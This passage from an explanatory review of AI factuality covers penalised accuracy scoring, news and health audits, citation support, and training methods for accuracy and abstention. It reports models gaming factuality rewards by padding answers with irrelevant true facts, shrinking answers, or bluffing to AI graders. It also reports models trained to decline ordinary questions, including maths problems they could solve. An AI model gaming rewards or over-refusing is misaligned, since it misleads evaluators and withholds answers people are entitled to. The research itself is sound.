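| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
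| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, because some of the inconsistent answers it withheld were right, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it.

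The researchers then repeated the experiment with the rule stated in each question. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, expressed as credit for abstaining. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining was pointless, the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer. This time the check raised every model's score at every penalty, though by only one or two points at a penalty of 0 and by 3 to 12 points at a penalty of 1. A developer using these scores would have a reason to adopt the check whichever penalty they cared about most.

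The stated rule also changed the comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions on the ordinary test, and the instruction to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. GPT-5 and Grok 4, which rarely declined, gained at most one percentage point. Most of the gap between them and Claude on the ordinary test therefore came from Claude declining more questions, not from it knowing less.

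At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, so fewer than 75% of its attempted answers were right, even though the question included the confidence threshold for answering. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

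A model that scores well under an open rubric may still behave badly elsewhere. People rarely attach a scoring rule to a question about their medication, so a model could learn to be careful in exams and still guess in conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a scoring rule are more realistic. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "probably 1837", which may be the most useful replies.

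Calibration scores capture some of that hedging, but they can't replace a penalty for errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports each model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score, but its stated confidence would not help the many people who ignore such warnings.

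### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced the best-known test that penalises errors on factual questions. The test began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. It measures the knowledge stored in a model, which matters even when the model can search the web, because choosing what to search for takes knowledge. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

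When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was slightly above zero. Grok 4 was the most accurate, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it guessed less. In the current results (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads on both measures, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The progress is greater than the difference in scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

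The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which it defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Claude Fable 5.2 does much worse on this measure. Its accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so, which makes its hallucination rate about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

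The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, and a very knowledgeable model has few such questions. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it doesn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 57% of 21%, or 12%. The table compares it with an imaginary cautious model that has a hallucination rate of 4%.

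| | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 50% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% |
| Declined or partly right | 9% | 48% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Net score at *L* = 1 | 67 | 48 |
| Net score at *L* = 9 | −29 | 32 |

Claude Fable 5.2 would be better for settling a bet about football, but someone checking a drug dose might prefer the cautious model. The −29 is only a recalculation, and Claude Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if the test stated a penalty of 9.

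Hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2's covers only roughly the hardest fifth, where its partial knowledge may make a wrong answer plausible. Vempala and his co-authors give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer that it doesn't know, while one with a little knowledge has to determine whether it has enough. This may help explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

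### Audits of news and health answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain questions with short, settled answers. People also ask chatbots why a strike began or whether a vaccine is safe, and they use finished products that search the web. Several organisations have tested these products on such questions and reported failure rates from below 10% to 90%. The rates differ mostly because the organisations chose different questions and counted different things as failures.

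The largest of these audits by number of human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers took the questions from what audiences searched for and did not pick them to cause mistakes. Across the broadcasters, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had produced them.

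The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and 20% of answers had such an error, with each of the four assistants between 18% and 22%. The 45% total came mainly from sourcing problems, as 31% of answers cited nothing, cited something that did not support the claim, or had a similar fault. Gemini had a serious sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%.

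The accuracy figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, because each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have made good sourcing harder. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. To guard against bias, they hid the assistants' names and had project teams review every significant problem that a journalist reported. That review could remove false alarms but was less likely to find errors the journalists had missed.

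Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May several assistants still named him as the current pope, and one of Copilot's answers did so while giving the date of his death. Assistants did better on questions with simple, stable answers. Not counting sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

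Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local news, the assistants refused to answer only 17, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites audits by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. In those audits, the share of questions that chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained access to live web search. NewsGuard linked this to a rise in false answers. Accuracy scores could explain the change, but so could web search and the wish to please customers.

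A chatbot's failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested chatbots on more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, while 90% of the same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers across all topics contained an error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude's answers used the best sources of the four, so good sources did not prevent errors.

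Measuring the share of answers that contain an error also penalises longer answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33% chance. A chatbot that writes fuller answers can therefore look much less accurate even when its individual claims are just as likely to be right, which is why some researchers score long answers claim by claim.

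Choosing questions is also a problem in health audits. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers chose these topics because misinformation about them is already common, so the failure rate of one half can't be applied to health questions in general, though it is alarming for someone asking about stem cell treatments. The answers were also 15 months old when BMJ Future Health (2026) covered the study, and the companies had released newer models.

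Other auditors ask only about claims they know to be false. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten falsehoods then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a larger test, also with NewsGuard, of 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Huo, the reporter, found that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims and tools, so they don't show that chatbots improved between January and August.

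| Audit | Date of answers | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 common news questions | An error that could materially mislead | 20% |
| Forum AI | By May 2026 | Over 3,100 on news topics | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| BMJ Group | February 2025 | 50 on health topics prone to misinformation | "Somewhat" or "highly" problematic | 50% |
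| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |

A chatbot that searches the web can find a correction to a false claim only after somebody has written one. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false stories before and after publishing its own articles on them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. A lack of good sources might explain the early errors, but a correct account was already online when the later ones occurred.

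Full Fact has also started to measure how answers change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several models gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking each question only once would not reveal that a model is right on some days and wrong on others.

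Accuracy can also vary by language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were still mainly in English, with English Wikipedia at the top. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. English sources may report different figures from local ones, so an error rate measured in English may be too low for people who use other languages.

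In the one direct comparison over time, EBU used only the BBC's own answers and found that the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, while the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. This is encouraging, but the samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the questions and some of the product versions differed.

### Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and AI graders

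If test questions and their answers appear online, a model may see them in training and score well by remembering them, so test makers keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000. This also lets it check for leaks, because a model that had memorised the published questions should do better on those than on the rest. According to Artificial Analysis, net scores across 86 models in October 2026 averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so no model can have gained much more than the others from memorising the public questions. Leaks don't seem to have inflated these results, unless the private questions have leaked too.

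Answer keys contain mistakes, and penalties for errors magnify their effect. Suppose that 3 of 100 reference answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would have 3 answers marked wrong, so its net score would be 94 at a penalty of 1, 88 at a penalty of 3 and 70 at a penalty of 9. These mistakes also matter more as models improve, because they could account for 5% of a model's recorded errors when it has 60, but a quarter when it has 12.

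A correct answer key can also go out of date. Anyone grading "Who is the Pope?" in May 2025 from a key written in March would have marked the right answer wrong. The EBU avoided this by telling its journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. That is practical for 30 questions but much harder for thousands. Large tests therefore favour facts that never change, even though many of the errors found in the news audits involved changing facts.

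Large tests also need automatic graders. The SimpleQA experiment produced more than 34,000 answers even before the researchers added penalties, whereas the 271 journalists graded about 11 answers each. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort each reply into right, wrong or not attempted. This is fairly easy when the reply is a name or a year, but harder when it is longer. The researchers cite evidence that AI graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, so a developer who selects models with such a grader will favour ones that bluff at length.

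More graders and stricter rules can reduce the problem. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, three AI judges mark each document against a list of criteria and check it against the source files. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This strongly discourages doubtful citations, but it doesn't encourage a model to turn down a task it can't do, because submitting nothing would also score zero.

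## Training models to get facts right

Developers can make a model's answers more accurate by rewarding true claims during training or by giving the model documents to consult when it answers. Either way, they need to measure how much of a long answer is true.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single mark of right or wrong hides most of what a developer needs to know. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a finer measure that much later work builds on. A language model splits the answer into *atomic facts*, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A checker then looks up each of them in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share that the source supports:

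$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, taught at Oxford and died in Paris."

| Claim | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes |
| Curie was born in 1867. | Yes |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Yes |
| Curie taught at Oxford. | No, she taught in Paris |
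| Curie died in Paris. | No, she died at a sanatorium in the French Alps |

The biography scores 3 out of 5, or 60%. Checking whole sentences would be less informative, because the second sentence contains one true claim and two false ones. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote also mixed true and false claims.

Human checkers gave ChatGPT an average accuracy score of 58% on biographies it wrote of 183 people. Its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic checker, which estimated the models' scores with an error of less than 2%. Automatic checking made it practical to use the score in training, where a model may write many thousands of answers.

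The score has weaknesses that matter more when it is used to train a model. It counts a true claim as unsupported if the source omits it, and it ignores everything the answer leaves out. Deleting the two false claims would raise the Curie biography's score to 100%, but so would replacing the whole text with "Marie Curie was a scientist."

### Preference training on more and less factual answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into training data without asking people to judge any answers. They had a small open model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored every biography against Wikipedia. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred.

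They trained on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. It minimises this penalty, where *w* is the preferred answer, *l* is the other answer, *π* is the probability that the model gives an answer, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability before training:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

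The penalty shrinks as the preferred answer's probability increases more, relative to its starting value, than the other answer's does. The number *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The formula is the same one used to predict people's preferences from rewards, with the change in each answer's probability in place of its reward.

Training raised the average number of correct claims in biographies written by Llama 2, an open model from Meta, from 12.2 to 17.1, and lowered the number of incorrect claims from 5.2 to 2.0. The biographies were of people outside the training set. Human checkers found a similar improvement in the older Llama 1, from 58% accuracy to 85%, so the gains did not appear only in the automatic checker's scores.

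Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", and asks a model 20 times. If the most common answer comes up 14 times, the claim scores 0.7. Training Llama 2 to prefer biographies with high scores cut its errors to 2.1 per biography, though correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. As with the consistency check on SimpleQA answers, disagreement among the answers suggests that the model is guessing, but a model may repeat a popular misconception all 20 times.

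### Reinforcement learning and its loopholes

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers, which becomes outdated as the model changes, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to long answers, partly because models trained to reason through mathematics and code had become less factual. For example, the share of claims that were supported was 10 points lower for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

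A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are correct may learn to write less, while one rewarded for the number of correct claims may learn to pad its answers. In an early experiment, researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

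Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set the importance of detail and relevance. The first part gives the Curie biography 3/6, or 0.5. Without its two false claims it would get 3/4, while "Marie Curie was a scientist" would get 1/2. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives longer answers a higher score among those without errors.

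The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose the trained model's answer over the original's.

| Reward | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
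| Accuracy and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The second reward produced the answers that scored highest on claim-by-claim accuracy but were the least useful, because the model filled them with true but irrelevant general statements. The relevance reward prevented this but slightly lowered accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version without a detail reward as their main model. DPO had reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. No people checked these results, so some of the gain could come from patterns in the answers that automatic checkers happen to score highly.

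Another approach is an all-or-nothing reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), an answer received a reward of 1 if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. A reward based on the share of supported claims did almost as well, at 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward left that score almost unchanged, at 53.9.

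All-or-nothing scoring can encourage short answers even more strongly, since every extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. This happened when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak, and tripling the penalty prevented it. With a suitable penalty, the model's biographies still shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were false.

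Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, got a worse result from an all-or-nothing reward, as their model left out more of the useful material. Their checker also failed answers containing claims that the evidence didn't mention, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues penalised only contradictions. The stricter rule may explain the omissions, because a model trained under it risks losing its reward whenever it adds a true but poorly documented detail.

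Wang and colleagues tried to solve this by specifying what each answer should contain. Two language models wrote a checklist for every question, and a third merged them. For Marie Curie, the required points might include her research on radioactivity and her Nobel Prizes, with her schooling as an optional extra. Required points are worth up to 0.8 in total, and optional points add up to 0.2 once the answer has covered all the required ones. The full reward is

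$$R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1B$$

where *G* is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, *C* is the checklist score, and *B* again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 46% | 16 |
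| Support only | 41% | 33% | 12 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 50% | 25 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but support improved less than a third as much as it did when support alone was rewarded. The weights help explain this. An answer scores at least 0.5 if it has no unsupported sentences and at most 0.5 if it has any. But the model seldom wrote an answer with none, so training mostly compared answers that had at least one, and the checklist determined which of these scored higher.

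*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a model trained to judge truthfulness, which avoids slow web searches during training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose penalty for false claims depends on how well its answer performs the medical task, so the model can't earn a good reward just by avoiding claims.

### Teaching a model new facts

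Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can make it worse at recalling facts it already had. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used varied prompts to collect 170 answers to each question from a Google model, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

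The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on the test fell as it did so. A simple equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer, each as a share of the whole training set. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned all the known facts but none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% after it has learned the rest. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of this loss. Training on facts the model recalled some of the time produced better results than training only on the facts it knew best.

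Researchers had suspected that training a model on new facts teaches it a general habit of stating things it doesn't know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different explanation. They taught a small model the countries of invented places. Some places had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of real place names, and others had random codes. If the model were learning a habit of making things up, both kinds should do similar harm. But after 10,000 new facts, accuracy on familiar questions fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the codes. After a million facts, the drop was 39 points with the realistic names and no more than 4 with the codes.

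Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. To prevent this, they saved a copy of the model after brief training on familiar facts, then taught the model new facts while penalising any change in its output probabilities relative to the copy. This reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. To teach only a style of answering, they could instead freeze the parts of the network that seem to store most facts.

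The harm from training on new facts also depends on which facts are new. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. A few unfamiliar facts did more harm if the model saw no familiar facts of the same type. Adding some familiar facts late in training undid much of the harm. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports only partial success from mixing old facts into the training data, so the timing or the choice of old facts may matter.

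These experiments mostly used small models and short questions, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even though the models had no option to decline. Still, they give developers a reason to check whether the ideal replies they collect contain facts that were missing from the model's earlier training. They also help explain why developers often supply new facts in documents instead of changing the model.

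### Looking things up

Supplying documents in this way is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Suppose someone asks where Marie Curie died. The system turns the question into a search query, such as "Marie Curie place of death", and a search engine returns web pages. If the documents are private, software has usually cut them into passages beforehand and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The system then fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. It adds the fetched text to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with a citation to the page it is supposed to have used. Deep research agents repeat this process, sometimes more than a hundred times, before writing a report.

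Retrieval helps with facts that are rare, recent or private, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Min and colleagues included Perplexity, an AI search engine, in their 2023 test. It could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia pages, and it scored 71.5%. The researchers examined 30 of the claims that Wikipedia didn't support, and found errors at several stages:

- Wikipedia was itself wrong in one case. One article credited a film director with several awards for a debut, although its own table listed one.
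- The model misread some passages. It turned a baseball player's award for pitcher of the week into pitcher of the year.
- Some answers repeated a journalist's praise of an actor as if it were fact.

The search can also return the wrong pages. About 15% of the claims in Perplexity's biographies were irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but every retrieval system still depends on finding good pages and reading them correctly. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* therefore adds a check of each claim after a medical model writes its answer, so the system can trace it to a source and correct it if necessary.

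### Whether the cited page supports the claim

A citation should let a reader check an answer, but even a working link to a relevant page may not support the sentence beside it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined the citations in reports that 14 models wrote on research questions using web search. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the specific claim.

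| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Across the 11 commercial models, support ranged from 39% to 77%. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages remained relevant, and the researchers suggest that the models confused facts from different pages as the amount of material grew.

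Part of the failure could come from how the claims were checked. If a passage had a citation only at the end, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it. The earlier sentences could therefore fail even if the page supported the last one, and reports based on more searching may contain more such passages. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false, because a claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain.

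Other studies report quite different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that 40% to 68% of citations were accurate in three public AI search engines, and 79% in GPT-5's deep research mode. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Du and colleagues on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The systems, questions and checkers all differed. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that automatic checkers disagree about which citations fail, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable. There is strong evidence that unsupported citations are common, but not for any single rate across AI search in general.

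Sometimes a model cites the wrong page for a claim that another page it retrieved supports. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that when the nearest citation didn't support a claim, another page cited in the same answer, or a search result that the answer didn't cite, often did. Claims that none of the retrieved pages supported were less accurate, and probably came from the model's memory. A link that doesn't support a claim is therefore some reason to doubt the claim, but doesn't show that it is false.

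A system can also represent its sources faithfully but choose the wrong ones. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the share of claims that match their citations by the share of appropriate sources that the system cited. If 90% of claims match but the system cites only 30% of the sources it should have used, it scores 27%.

Developers can train against these failures if the reward depends on more than the presence of a link. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses several layers of checks. The first passes any main claim that cites a real document on the right topic, even if the claim exaggerates what the document says. Later layers check for exaggeration. Rewarding only the first layer would train the model to attach plausible links, even to exaggerated claims.

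### What better factual training cannot fix

Rewards can change how a model uses its knowledge, but they add little knowledge. When Wang and colleagues asked their trained Qwen3 models for biographies without providing documents, more than 99% of the answers contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward was used in training. The models needed either more facts or a way to look them up.

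Retrieval can't settle questions on which good sources disagree. Claim-by-claim scoring has the same problem, since Min and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies mostly meet these conditions, but forecasts and policy arguments don't.

The basic score also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers the score no more than a wrong date for the drug's approval. The score does not detect when an answer accurately lists a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction. A checklist would expose the omission only if its writer had included the interaction.

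Even when a citation supports a claim, it may not be good enough evidence to act on. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose as a separate question from whether it exists and supports the claim. A trial in healthy adults may fully support a sentence about a safe dose and still be a poor guide for a child with kidney disease. If the model can find no better evidence, more accurate recall will not help, and it has to express doubt or decline to answer.

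## Training models to express uncertainty or decline to answer

A model that lacks the answer can still be useful by declining or by saying how likely its best guess is to be right. Developers can train both behaviors with rewards that work like the scoring rules for factual tests.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers ask the model each training question many times, replace the reference answer with "I don't know" if the model never answers correctly, and train the model on the resulting labels. But the model may learn to decline questions in general, including ones it could answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained a model this way on factual questions and then gave it school maths problems. It declined 91% of them, although the original model had solved 83%.

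### Rewards for three outcomes

Wei and colleagues got better results with reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, so they changed the reward for abstaining to 0. A model maximises this reward by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

In their training method, the model writes a group of replies to each question. Training makes a reply more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. The size of the change depends on the reply's *advantage*:

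$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The table gives the top half of this fraction for an abstention in three groups of four replies.

| Replies in the group | If abstaining earns −1 | If abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | −1 | −0.25 |

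The two-outcome reward never favours abstention. The three-outcome reward favours it whenever the wrong answers outnumber the right ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and gave it retrieved documents to consult.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
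| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-outcome reward, the three-outcome reward lowered the share of right answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20. The model trained with it also declined the questions it should have. On a set so hard that almost no method got any right, it declined 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the two-outcome reward was wrong nearly every time.

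The researchers then varied the reward for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and *r* for an abstention, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeded (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Correctness threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
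| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining best balances errors against abstentions, because a negative reward produced more errors and a positive one made the model decline too often. But their main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, also counts an abstention as zero, which favors the neutral reward. If each abstention earns half a point instead, the same results give about 52 for the positive reward and 49 for the neutral one. If each abstention loses half a point, the neutral reward still scores highest, with 25 against 23 for the negative reward. Zero is therefore a sensible default, but a higher reward suits a developer who values caution more.

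A more elaborate version gave abstention a reward of 1 on questions that the original model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. It did worse, lowering the score from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suspect that the list of unanswerable questions went out of date as the model improved during training.

### Models that decline everything

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried similar rewards on two small open models, IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen3. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options, plus "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined to answer.

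| Reward for abstaining | Correctness threshold | Granite (2 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

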